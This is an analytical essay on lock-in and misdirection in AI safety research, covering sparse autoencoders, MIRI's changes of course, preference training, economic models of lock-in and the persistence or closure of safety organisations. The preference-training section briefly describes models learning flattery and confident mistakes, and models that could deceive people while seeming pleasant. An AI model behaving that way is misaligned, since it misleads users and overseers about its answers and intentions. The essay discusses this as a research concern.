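Some people think the pragmatic turn was itself the mistake. One commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and imagined Newton or Darwin trying. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warned that researchers who compare every method with simple alternatives will keep whatever scores well and stop trying to understand the model. If these critics are right, DeepMind's team gave up a sound direction for a worse one.

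On the evidence so far, sparse autoencoders look like a reasonable bet that partly failed. The possible gain in 2023 was very large, and the negative results were specific, public and influential. The charge of misdirection is more convincing for some of the later work, such as small improvements to the autoencoders' technical scores after spring 2025, by which time the DeepMind team had advised people to study the method's limitations first. The early work can still be criticized for not comparing autoencoders with linear probes sooner. Probes were already familiar and needed few resources, so researchers could have made the comparison before dozens of people had spent a year or more on autoencoders.

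### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, is one of the oldest organisations in the field and has changed course several times. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky at first assumed that a more intelligent machine would be more moral. He decided he was completely wrong, and the institute turned to the alignment problem around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012, according to MIRI's own history, it focused on building communities interested in catastrophic risks and clear reasoning.

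In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took up what it called agent foundations, a mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions, including about itself. In 2017 it shifted its main focus again, to more engineering-heavy projects. It was looking for a way to build advanced AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the process of repeated small adjustments that produces nearly all modern AI systems.

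MIRI's 2017 projects failed, though people sometimes mistakenly describe this as the failure of its mathematical agenda. Donors had supported the projects generously. In the two years to December 2019, MIRI doubled its alignment research team, and it was raising another $1 million to keep growing. In 2020 it spent a little over $7.4 million and received $4.38 million from Coefficient Giving.

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported "limited progress" on the work its leaders had been most excited about. Nate Soares, the executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old projects, and others looked for new ones. The institute also decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser while its plans were unsettled.

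The institute took almost four years to conclude that the 2017 projects weren't working, and another three to settle on a replacement. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research.

Whether this was misdirection depends on what else the researchers could have done in those years. Someone who thinks advanced AI already seemed likely in 2017 to come from gradient descent will say the researchers should have studied the systems companies were building. The institute's leaders disagreed. Even after giving up on their own projects, they remained pessimistic about most alternatives in the field, so by their standards the researchers had missed little.

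The negative result was of little use to anyone else because MIRI kept most of the work private by default. Outsiders learned that some able people had tried something and lost hope, but little about what they had tried. Soares didn't know whether the problem was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI stopped partly because it thought the work was going too slowly to be ready before very powerful AI arrived, so a theory that would work in thirty years could count as a failure here without being wrong.

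The institute's experience is better evidence about switching losses. Some researchers left because the new direction didn't suit them as well as the old projects had. The organisation could use its reputation and arguments in policy work, but most of its technical research was of little use there. Work on the mathematical agenda continues. Researchers at several organisations study agent foundations, and some of the institute's 2020 publications, such as Vanessa Kosoy's work on how an agent should reason when none of its hypotheses is true, belong to a line of research in which papers were still appearing in 2025.

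### Training on human preferences

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of teaching an AI system a goal that nobody can easily write down. A person looks at two examples of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each example a score r, so that the chance of a person preferring A to B is

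exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The system then practises getting high scores from the reward model. In the best-known demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

The researchers saw this as a step towards alignment, and no product on the market needed it. Five years later OpenAI used it to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

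Preference training is now part of what the consultancy Arb Research calls iterative alignment, a wider group of methods that adjust models by optimising their outputs. Arb loosely estimates that more than 500 people at AI companies work on these methods full time, not far below the total of about 600 technical researchers at all the safety organisations in the 2025 count.

One can call this the most successful alignment research so far. It makes models more helpful and more likely to refuse dangerous requests, and the industry adopted it without any law requiring it. Critics say that it was misdirected for three reasons:

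- It turned language models into good products, which brought more money and people into the race to build powerful AI.
- It trains models to produce what people approve of, which can include flattery and confident mistakes.
- Companies would have invented it as soon as they had a chatbot to sell.

The first and third criticisms are hard to combine at full strength, because together they blame safety researchers for speeding up the race but treat the benefits of their method as inevitable. If companies would have developed the method at about the same time anyway, the researchers can't have accelerated the race by much. If the researchers brought it forward by two years, they are responsible for two years of extra commercial progress, but also for two years of better-behaved models and experience in training them.

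The second criticism is that iterative alignment may stop working as AI becomes more capable. Arb Research lists the assumptions behind it, including that models can't easily deceive people without practice and that they learn roughly human concepts. If these assumptions hold, preference training and similar methods may solve much of the problem, but otherwise they could produce a model that is dangerous despite being pleasant to use, and the pleasantness would make the danger harder to notice.

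Whether this work counts as misdirected depends heavily on when it was done. In 2017 only a few people were working on the method and its commercial use was years away, so it is hard to argue that they had something much better to do. A donor who pays for ordinary preference training in 2026 is funding work that hundreds of company employees already do. She might still add something by funding work on tasks where people can't tell which of two answers is better, although companies increasingly need that too.

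### How often the first direction is wrong

Sparse autoencoders have not revealed a model's true concepts. The institute abandoned its 2017 projects. Preference training works well enough for commercial products, but it is still unclear whether more powerful systems will be safe. An estimate of q based on these three cases would probably be below a half.

That would be a mistake, because they are well known for having changed course or caused an argument. An agenda that makes steady progress for eight years doesn't lead to a famous announcement, and neither does a small one that two people quietly drop.

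The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, Arb's annual survey of the field, gives a broader count. It covers about 70 research agendas in the year to November 2025. The reviewers found no public output from eight agendas and organisations they knew to be active, and listed three more as inactive. Together these make up roughly one in six or seven of those covered.

A lack of public outputs can have several causes, however. One of the eight is Safe Superintelligence, a company that may prefer to work in secret. The three inactive entries include half of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, which housed many projects. Three of the eight are better evidence of turnover. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) listed them among the agendas with public outputs, so they went quiet within about a year.

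Some agendas grew quickly. In 2025 the reviewers counted 17 papers and posts on emergent misalignment, which had no entry the year before. Emergent misalignment is the discovery that training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in general. The reviewers also counted 22 papers and posts on AI control and 44 on sparse autoencoders, the second-longest list in the review. DeepMind's team stepped back from sparse autoencoders that same year.

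These numbers don't cleanly measure growth and decline. The whole review had about 800 links in 2025 and 300 in 2024, but the reviewers say they also searched harder, and they estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year. They redrew many of the categories as well. A commenter from AE Studio, one of the groups in the review, pointed out that the titles listed for its work seemed to be invented, so individual entries need checking.

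Work on an agenda also sometimes continues after the agenda is said to have ended. In 2023, *Appendices to the live agendas* listed debate as a dead idea but noted that it now went by another name. Debate is a proposal to have AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. In 2025, debate was back under its old name with six new papers. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, but research on one of the team's main ideas, using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, continued elsewhere.

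Even a perfect count of the agendas that ended would not give q, because a wrong direction can attract 44 papers a year and a good one can end when its only funder loses interest. If few agendas end, researchers may be choosing well, or they may find it hard to leave or to tell whether their work is succeeding.

Hindsight makes all of this look easier than it was. *EIS XIII* reads like a clear warning to someone who knows what DeepMind found ten months later. A reader in May 2024 had also seen Anthropic's striking examples and couldn't know whether the warning or the examples would matter more. A fairer method would be to take every agenda on the 2023 list and compare what its supporters expected by 2026 with what happened. This would avoid choosing cases after seeing the results, though it would still leave open what those supporters could have done instead.

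We can learn more from the three cases about how hard it is to change direction. DeepMind's interpretability researchers look closer to the model's low switching loss of 0.3, at which a wrong first choice did little damage, and the specialists who left the institute look closer to 0.9. But DeepMind kept paying its researchers while they looked for something better to work on. A nonprofit whose grant is for sparse autoencoders might have to persuade its funder before it could change direction.

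## How a research agenda becomes hard to leave

Researchers may keep using a method after they have lost faith in it because switching would take too much time, effort or money. Economists call this lock-in. A whole field can be locked in to a research agenda, which is a set of questions, methods and assumptions that a group of researchers shares for years. Lock-in becomes entrenchment when people or organisations that benefit from the agenda can defend it, for instance by rejecting job applicants who would work on something else.

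Under this definition, researchers who sincerely believe in a bad agenda are mistaken rather than locked in, since better evidence might change their minds. The two cases can be hard to tell apart from outside, because someone who has spent ten years on a method has little reason to look for evidence against it.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, who doubt that lock-in often does harm, set a stricter test in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They pointed out that an early choice can last for decades and still be the best one. A choice can also be sensible when people make it, turn out badly and cost too much to undo. They counted lock-in as a real failure only if somebody knew, or could have known, of a feasible change that was worth its cost, and nobody made it. If retraining fifty researchers costs more than the field would gain from a better agenda, the field is right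 to keep its current one.

That test is fair for a field that has already trained the fifty people. A funder who is still deciding whether to train them can avoid the retraining cost, so for her it counts as part of the switching loss, even if everyone behaves sensibly later.

### What holds researchers in place

Tools are the most visible cause. After Google DeepMind released its autoencoders for the Gemma models, a student could start a project on them without training her own, while a method without such a collection might take her months to set up. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing methods, have a similar effect because a method with a different aim will usually score badly on them. It is sensible for a student to choose the agenda that already has good tools, and she then adds her own to it.

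Shared tools can also make an agenda look better established than it is. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argued that researchers who adopt the same assumptions, methods and datasets become more likely to confirm one another's findings, even if a different approach would not support them. For example, ten groups that rely on the same flawed autoencoders may confirm one another's results because they share the flaw.

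Supervisors mostly teach what they know and propose projects whose results they can judge, and after a few years some of their students become supervisors themselves. Moving away from one's training is hard even at the start of a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who applied to a doctoral programme in a new discipline were less likely to get in, though having a referee who published in that discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage. Those who got in were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. Two AI safety agendas are usually much closer together than two disciplines, so moving between them should be easier, but newcomers to a small field probably also need somebody inside it to vouch for them.

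The people who work on an agenda help decide who joins them. They interview candidates, review papers and advise funders, applying the standards of their own work. Even in good faith, an interpretability researcher may be unable to tell whether a proposal on agent foundations is good, and will tend to score it below one she understands.

Reputation also ties researchers to an agenda. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reported that researchers who became one standard deviation more specialised received about a quarter more citations per paper. The reward was larger for early-career researchers, who make up most of the people that early capacity building brings into AI safety.

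Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *The pivot penalty in research* that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had. They used 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents, according to Nature Asia. They reported the penalty at every career stage. Many scientists turned to COVID-19 research during the pandemic, and those from distant fields had much less impact even though demand for such research was high.

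However, the anonymous reviewer in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) thought that Hill and colleagues had said too little about the benefits of moving, and that changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the result. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive tenth of scientists changed topic less than average in their first twelve years, but more than average later. Perhaps changing topic helps experienced scientists, or successful ones are better able to take the risk.

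There are also good reasons to share an agenda. Researchers who use the same methods can check one another's results, build on them and train newcomers from the same materials. If the roughly 600 technical researchers at AI safety organisations were spread evenly over the 70 agendas in Arb Research's 2025 survey, each agenda would have fewer than nine people. With so few people on each, the field could lose as much from abandoning ideas before they are fully tested as from staying with one too long.

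### When newcomers follow the crowd

Suppose a field has eleven researchers, ten on agenda A and one on agenda B. Newcomers arrive one at a time and can't judge either agenda, so the probability that each joins an agenda equals that agenda's current share of the field. This might happen if newcomers find jobs through whichever researchers they meet.

The first newcomer joins A with probability 10/11. The expected number of people on A is then 10 + 10/11 out of 12, which is again a share of 10/11. The same is true for every later newcomer, so A's expected final share is about 91%, regardless of how good A is.

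The actual share varies around that average, but B has only about one chance in a thousand, (1/2)¹⁰, of ending up with a majority. If the field had started with two people on A and one on B, B's chance would have been one in four. With one on each, every final split would have been equally likely. So a funder who finds one researcher on each agenda and pays for nine more on A also raises A's expected share of everyone who comes later from 50% to 91%.

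Real newcomers know something about merit. Suppose A starts with 10 people and B with 1, but B's work is visibly better, so each person on B attracts newcomers at twice the rate of each person on A. Ignoring chance, whenever A grows by a factor of g, B grows by a factor of g². They are equal in size when 10g = g², at 100 people each, so B overtakes A only after the field has grown from 11 people to 200.

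At 40% a year, roughly the rate at which AI safety's workforce grew between 2022 and 2025, this would take almost nine years. If the field doubled every year, it would take just over four. Rapid growth speeds up the correction here because only newcomers choose between A and B, though it is usually part of the worry about lock-in. The example assumes that nobody moves from A to B, and even a few people moving would shorten the wait.

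### Increasing returns

In the recruitment example, joining the larger group brings no advantage. The economist Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied a stronger case, in which a technology improves as more people adopt it. One of his examples, which Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reproduced in order to criticise it, gives these payoffs to a new adopter:

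| Previous adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first person chooses A because it gives 10 and B gives 4. A then becomes slightly better while B stays at 4, so the next person has even more reason to choose A. After a hundred people have chosen A, a newcomer gets 20 from it. She would have got 34 from B if the others had chosen B instead.

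An earlier version of the model, in Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), allows for different tastes. Half the adopters prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. If each adopter adds 1 to a technology's payoff, and everyone values their favourite at 5 more than the other, both technologies gain users until one leads by more than 5. From then on, even people who prefer the other technology choose the leader. Because arrivals are random, one technology is certain to gain such a lead eventually, but nobody can predict which.

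This outcome is more severe than the one in the recruitment example, where B still attracts some newcomers, but it requires stronger assumptions. Arthur assumed that people must choose as soon as they arrive, that their payoff depends on earlier choices but not later ones, and that nobody can cut the price of a technology to win users. The table also assumes that the technology that starts out worse improves faster with use. Otherwise, the group would lose nothing by choosing A.

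Researchers often break some of these assumptions. They can work on two agendas, or wait a year before committing to either. More importantly, an agenda may become less rewarding as it gets crowded, because the first few teams find the easy results. Arthur showed that when returns diminish in this way, the technologies share the market and early accidents stop mattering. The fifth team to work on sparse autoencoders probably gained from the tools that the first four had built, but it's less clear that the fiftieth team gained anything from the work of the forty-ninth.

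### Who would pay for a better choice

Liebowitz and Margolis's main objection was that somebody can usually profit from moving a group out of a bad choice. If a company owned technology B, it could pay early adopters to take it and recover the money later. In Arthur's table, the first adopter would need a payment of about 6. Each later adopter would need slightly less, until B became as good as A after twenty adoptions. If payoffs rise evenly between the columns, the total subsidy would be about 60. If the company waited until fifty people had chosen A, the total would be about 200, which may still be worth paying if hundreds more adopters are expected.

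Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked the best-known examples of lock-in. One is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists are said to be stuck with although August Dvorak designed a much better one in the 1930s. They traced most of the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard to Dvorak himself, who had even supervised the US Navy study that people cite in its favour. Another is Betamax, supposedly a better video format that lost to VHS. Betamax had a two-year head start, but VHS overtook it within months of offering four-hour recording, which customers wanted more than a small cassette. They concluded that harmful lock-in in markets is "rare or nonexistent".

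Others take a position in between. *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010) quotes a review of Doug Puffert's history of railway gauges, the widths between the rails. According to the review, railway builders lacked perfect foresight, but they understood that early choices would attract imitators and tried to lock in the gauge they preferred. The review left open whether the gauges that won were efficient.

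The objection is weaker for research than for video recorders. Liebowitz and Margolis wrote that less is known about lock-in outside markets, and they were less confident that people would escape it where nobody can own or sell the better alternative. Nobody owns AI control or agent foundations, so someone who moves fifty researchers to a better agenda can't charge them for it. A philanthropic funder comes closest to the company in the example, because she can pay the first few people on an unpopular agenda until it has its own tools and results. But she has to know which agenda is better, and if she is wrong, she won't lose customers the way Betamax did.

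### What happens after a leading scientist dies

It is hard to test whether prominent researchers keep a field from changing direction, because they are often prominent for good reasons. To test this, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared the 3,076 narrow subfields in which those scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

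After a scientist died, papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%, and after five years this rise had offset the collaborators' decline. The increase was largest among the most-cited papers. Non-collaborators' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by 38%, while their least-cited papers did not increase. Most of the growth came from researchers new to the subfield, who worked on its main questions but drew on more recent ideas from elsewhere.

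The scientists had rarely blocked anybody directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Outsiders apparently stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure. Outsiders' papers increased by 13% after the deaths of the more frequently cited half of the scientists, compared with about 4% for the other half.

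Friends and colleagues may have kept some subfields closed to outsiders. Where a scientist's collaborators sat on NIH panels, outsiders' papers did not increase after the scientist died, while elsewhere they rose by 14%. They also rose by only 7% in subfields whose papers were very similar to one another, compared with 22% where papers were less similar. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the second difference could be due to chance and subfields with well-connected collaborators may differ in other ways.

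The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Even the main result therefore does not show that science would do better without its leaders. Azoulay and colleagues thought that the eminent scientists' overall contribution was probably positive, and that keeping outsiders away could help a very young field build on shared methods. They declined to draw policy conclusions and warned against applying their results to fields with a different structure.

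AI safety is small enough for a few people to deter others in this way, even without controlling money or jobs. But many people enter AI safety from other fields every year, and the life-science results suggest that such newcomers bring the new ideas. They may find it harder to enter research on the most advanced models, which usually requires permission from the companies that own them. Azoulay and colleagues expected insiders to have an advantage wherever researchers need scarce and expensive equipment.

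### The price of a new topic

A funder who wants established researchers to change direction can offer them money. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much it takes, using NIH calls for research on particular topics. According to ACSH, an American science advocacy group, Myers compared the wording of each call with the abstracts of scientists' earlier papers and looked at how far from their own work the scientists were willing to apply.

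Getting scientists to move to even slightly different topics took a lot of money. According to the 2018 version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. However, Myers also found that the targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

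An extra $1 million a year is a third of the budget of the twelve-person research group imagined at the start, so nobody could redirect AI safety very often at that price. For most of the field, the price is probably much lower. A senior NIH grantee typically has a laboratory, staff and grants that fit her old topic, and she may get nothing if she applies to work on a new one. A salaried AI safety researcher can often change projects if her manager agrees. The manager may be harder to persuade, especially if she has raised money for the old agenda and hired specialists to work on it.

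### Why large fields change slowly

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects. They measured how stable the ranking of each subject's fifty most-cited papers was from one year to the next. A value of 1 means that the order stayed the same, and 0 means that one year's order was unrelated to the next year's. The predicted value was 0.25 for a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for a subject with 100,000.

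New papers also became less likely to displace old ones. Chu and Evans called a paper disruptive if later work tended to cite it without citing the papers it had built on. By this measure, about 49% of papers were disruptive in a subject that published 1,000 a year, and 13% in a subject that published 100,000. They argued that people who can't keep up with new papers judge them by how they relate to famous work, and that too many new ideas arrive at once for any of them to spread.

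Chu and Evans found an effect of field size after allowing for time, but could not rule out other explanations. A field may grow because its researchers have found something good, and they may keep citing it for the same reason. Citations are also a weak measure of whether a field is stuck. The most-cited paper in molecular biology every year since 1982 describes a method for measuring protein, yet the field has kept advancing. A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), calls its argument "very plausible" but makes an exception for new tools that a small laboratory can test for itself, such as CRISPR gene editing and deep learning.

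AI safety produced about 800 papers and posts in 2025, which puts it near the small end of the range of fields in Chu and Evans's data, where the most-cited work changes quickly. Even with five times as many people, it would publish far fewer than 100,000 papers a year. But many safety researchers also publish in general AI research, one of the ten largest subjects in that data, and want jobs and recognition there. Fashions in that much larger field could keep a safety agenda in place even without pressure from within AI safety.

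### Short-lived tools

AI safety researchers also have to replace their tools more often than most biologists do. Each autoencoder is trained for one model, so researchers have to train another when a company releases a new model. A group that changes agenda at that point gives up little that it would otherwise have kept. This may partly explain why DeepMind's interpretability team could change direction within a year.

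Reputations and personal ties keep people in a research agenda for longer than tools do. A researcher's reputation survives the release of a new model, and a mentor who has trained twenty people in one method will still be reviewing their applications after the software has changed. In AI safety, reputations and personal ties are probably a more serious cause of lock-in than tools or equipment.

AI systems that write research code should make it easier to try an unfamiliar method, but they may not make researchers more adventurous. FQxI's *Risky Business* described a study by James Evans, who also worked on the study of large fields, and others that covered 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many articles and advanced faster in their careers, but AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. Scientists who already preferred safe topics may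 simply have adopted AI sooner. But if the tools caused the pattern, they could attract more people to a popular safety agenda even while making it easier to leave.

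## Organisations that outlive their purpose

An organisation can outlast its founders' research agenda. People who rely on its payroll, office and well-known name may want it to continue after its work has stopped being useful.

### Goal displacement

Goal displacement happens when an organisation's survival or routine replaces its original purpose. The sociologist Robert Merton described one form of it in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy. An office adopts a rule because it serves some purpose, then trains staff to follow it and promotes them for doing so. After some years, the staff follow the rule even when it defeats that purpose. In Merton's words, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value", and the office can no longer adjust easily when circumstances change.

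In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund described a mild case. The fund had made small grants for AI safety since 2017. Some of the grants that most excited the manager went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to politics. These took up a lot of time and were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the fund. The manager gradually began "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". The manager thought this trade was reasonable for CEA, but not one to keep making personally, and gave it as one reason for closing the fund in August 2026.

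An organisation can have good reason to change its goal. It may have achieved the old one, or learned that the old one was a mistake, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did with its 2017 projects. Sociologists call an honest change of this kind goal succession. From outside it can look like goal displacement, because in both cases the same people keep their jobs and start raising money for something else.

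A funder deciding whether to keep such an organisation can ignore its history and compare what it would do next with what its people and money would do elsewhere. Suppose a group's work is worth 8 a year, its staff and budget would produce 10 a year in other organisations, and closing it would cause a one-off loss of 3 from job-hunting and lost contacts. Over one year, keeping the group open is worth 8 and closing it is worth 7. Over five years, keeping it open is worth 40 and closing it is worth 47. A funder who looks only one year ahead will therefore renew the grant every year, and the group could last indefinitely without anyone acting in bad faith.

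### Why weak organisations survive

In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organisations change slowly because donors, customers and recruits prefer ones that work reliably and can account for what they do. To be reliable, an organisation has to reproduce the same structure day after day, which makes it hard to change. Hannan and Freeman called this structural inertia. They thought that more rigid organisations are more likely to survive, but that organisations don't start out rigid.

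Structural inertia is relative to how fast the outside world changes. A research group that takes a year to change direction would be nimble in a field where the problems stay the same for a decade, but might be seriously out of date in AI safety, where companies release new models every few months.

Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, developed a theory in which the typical organisation in a closed population becomes more inert over time. New groups keep joining AI safety, so it is not a closed population. More than 60% of the technical organisations listed in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) started in 2022 or later, so selection has had little time to make the field inert.

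The survival of a bad organisation needs a different explanation from inertia, which explains why a good one might change slowly. *Permanently Failing Organizations* (Meyer and Zucker, 1989) argues that performance and persistence have different causes. Managers have a lot of influence over how well an organisation performs, but whether it persists depends on the competing interests of its owners, managers, workers and the public. Some of these people benefit more from its existence than from its results.

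People could keep an AI safety nonprofit going for years even if none of them thought its work was very good. A researcher might need the salary, and perhaps the visa that comes with it. Former trainees might want the name on their CVs to stay respectable, and a donor who has recommended the group to friends might not want to tell them it failed.

### The polio charity

The best-known example of goal succession is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that became known as the March of Dimes. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio. Thousands of volunteers raised money for it, and a 1954 field trial showed that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked. By 1957, when David Sills of Columbia University published a study of the volunteers, the charity had nearly achieved its purpose. According to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight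 Against Polio*, the charity had to decide what to do with its volunteers' energy and devotion once they had finished the job.

March of Dimes kept going and began working on birth defects. In 2003 it launched a campaign against premature birth, and it now describes its aim as the health of all mothers and babies.

The first of these changes looks like a good use of existing capacity. The switching loss, as defined in the earlier model, was probably low, because people who can raise money for polio research can also raise it for research on birth defects. A new charity would have needed years to recruit as many volunteers. In its account of its history, March of Dimes credits research breakthroughs with helping to save thousands of babies.

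But that is the charity's own view, and it doesn't show what would have happened if the charity had closed. Its donors might have given to other medical charities that did as much good, or they might have stopped giving. The later broadening of its mission is more worrying. Improving the health of mothers and babies, unlike defeating polio, is a task that will never be finished, so the March of Dimes need never again ask whether its job is done.

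AI safety has a smaller and more disputed example in Ought, a nonprofit that did alignment research with the mission to "scale up good reasoning". It changed direction several times, and at one point ran a prediction market. In September 2023 it turned its research tool, Elicit, into a separate company and moved most of its staff there. A contractor who spent several weeks mapping the field in 2026 complained in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* that donors had paid for the research behind a for-profit business.

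A friend of Elicit's founders replied that the donors were probably pleased. They estimated that Ought had spent about $10 million as a nonprofit and recovered $8 million, which it can now give away, by selling its shares in Elicit. Elicit also helps scientists reason better, which was the stated mission. But anyone who gave specifically for alignment research got less of it than they had probably hoped for.

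### The argument applied to AI safety

Critics of early building worry that many new organisations will persist without being useful. Their argument has four steps:

1. Founders and staff depend on their organisation for income and standing.
2. Donors rarely see what effect its work has.
3. Nobody gains much by closing it.
4. Weak organisations therefore persist and hold on to experienced people whom the field needs elsewhere.

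Five endings since 2023 provide some evidence:

| What ended | When | Who decided | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone's offices in Berkeley | March 2023 | The team that ran them | Doubts about the community they served |
| Future of Humanity Institute | April 2024 | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | None made public |
| Center for AI Policy | 2025 | Its staff, after funding ran short | Lack of money |
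| Arkose | 2025 | Its staff, after funders turned it down | Lack of money |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Announced August 2026 | Its managers | Better uses of their time, and legal difficulties |

### Who can afford to close

The people who chose to close something had little to lose. Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers made grants part-time and had other work that felt more valuable to them, such as running organisations or doing research. Lightcone, which builds offices and websites for people worried about catastrophic risks, closed a project, but the organisation survived and in 2026 started a new grantmaking system, Lightcone Commons.

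The Lightcone case is still striking because the team closed popular offices, which an organisation that cared mainly about its own survival would have kept open. According to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, the offices cost roughly $1.4 million a year, and between 500 and 600 people used them over about a year and a half. The team had planned to move them to a nearby building. In an announcement reposted in *Open and Welcome Thread February 2023* (2023), it said it had instead decided on "a clean break" so that it could step back and rethink.

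Founders and staff with no other project have more to lose if their organisation closes. The Center for AI Policy and Arkose closed only once they were short of money, which fits the first step of the argument. However, experienced people in AI safety can often find other work, so they should depend less on their employer than the staff of most charities do. The Future of Humanity Institute lost its lead researchers and many junior ones because of a hiring freeze, but some of those who left started or joined new nonprofits.

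### What donors can see

The Center for AI Policy was a small group in Washington that lobbied for strong AI safety laws. In two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers, and in three cases an office accepted their changes to a draft bill. A former staff member wrote in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* that "we don't really know" what this work achieved.

Arkose tried to interest experienced machine learning professionals in AI safety through one-on-one calls. According to *Arkose is Closing*, it spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. Of the 52% who gave feedback, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement, which is about 40% of everyone it called. They gave this feedback immediately after the call, before they could have changed careers. Arkose surveyed them again after six months, but it was reluctant to publish individual successes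 for privacy reasons.

Donors find it hard to see what AI safety organisations achieve, but this doesn't mean weak organisations will survive, because a donor who can't tell whether a group is succeeding may just as easily stop funding it as continue. Arkose, an AI safety organisation that closed, had applied to every major funder of its kind of work and received little or no explanation for the rejections. It may have been a good organisation that closed because it lacked evidence of its results, or the funders may have known something they didn't share.

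Donors can sometimes see how well a group is run even when they can't measure its results. People familiar with the Center for AI Policy's funders told a former staff member of the center that the group's own mistakes had contributed to its money problems. It had hired too fast, some employees were in the wrong jobs, and two members of the founding team left early. The former staff member still blamed funders for holding advocacy to too high a standard. By the same account, advocacy receives less than 3% of AI safety funding.

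### What anyone gains by closing

The third step of the argument is most plausible when a group closes outright. Its staff lose their jobs, while other people benefit from the money. Some groups close without explaining what went wrong. AI Safety Support coached newcomers to the field. When it closed, a commenter on *Shutting Down AI Safety Support* asked why such a valued project had ended.

When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, its managers kept control of up to three quarters of the remaining money, which they planned to give away mainly through Lightcone Commons. The rest, about $1 million, went to a new fund with a new team. The managers did not pass on the old fund's name, because they thought its record reflected the judgement of particular people and that the new team should earn its own reputation. The charity evaluator Giving What We Can took the same view and, in *Our plans for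 the Risks and Resilience Fund*, declined to rely on its earlier evaluation of the old fund for the new one.

Combining organisations can bring much larger rewards. Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a research group that brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. Its founders expected to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)* they argued that researchers with different theories would learn from each other faster in one building, and that a larger group could afford the security it might need to work with the most advanced models. They also wrote that a single large organisation would raise money more easily.

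That last reason would apply even if the merger did not help the research. The founders seem aware of some of the dangers. They plan to let each research director choose a direction and hire staff independently, and they acknowledge that Resolution might worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting them.

Other apparent closures are mostly changes of name. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026 but kept making important forecasting grants through other funds.

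### How many people weak organisations hold

The harm a weak organisation does depends on who works there. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* describes a great many websites that somebody started enthusiastically and then abandoned, leaving an email address and a statement about the importance of AI safety. These may stay online for years, but they use almost no money or staff.

A failing organisation is a bigger problem when it has good managers. In the example at the start, one manager could direct four researchers well. If two such managers stay at an organisation that achieves nothing, the field loses their supervision of eight researchers, and more money won't quickly replace the managers. The most capable staff may leave a failing organisation first because they have the best alternatives. This would limit the loss of people, but the organisation could still keep using up grants.

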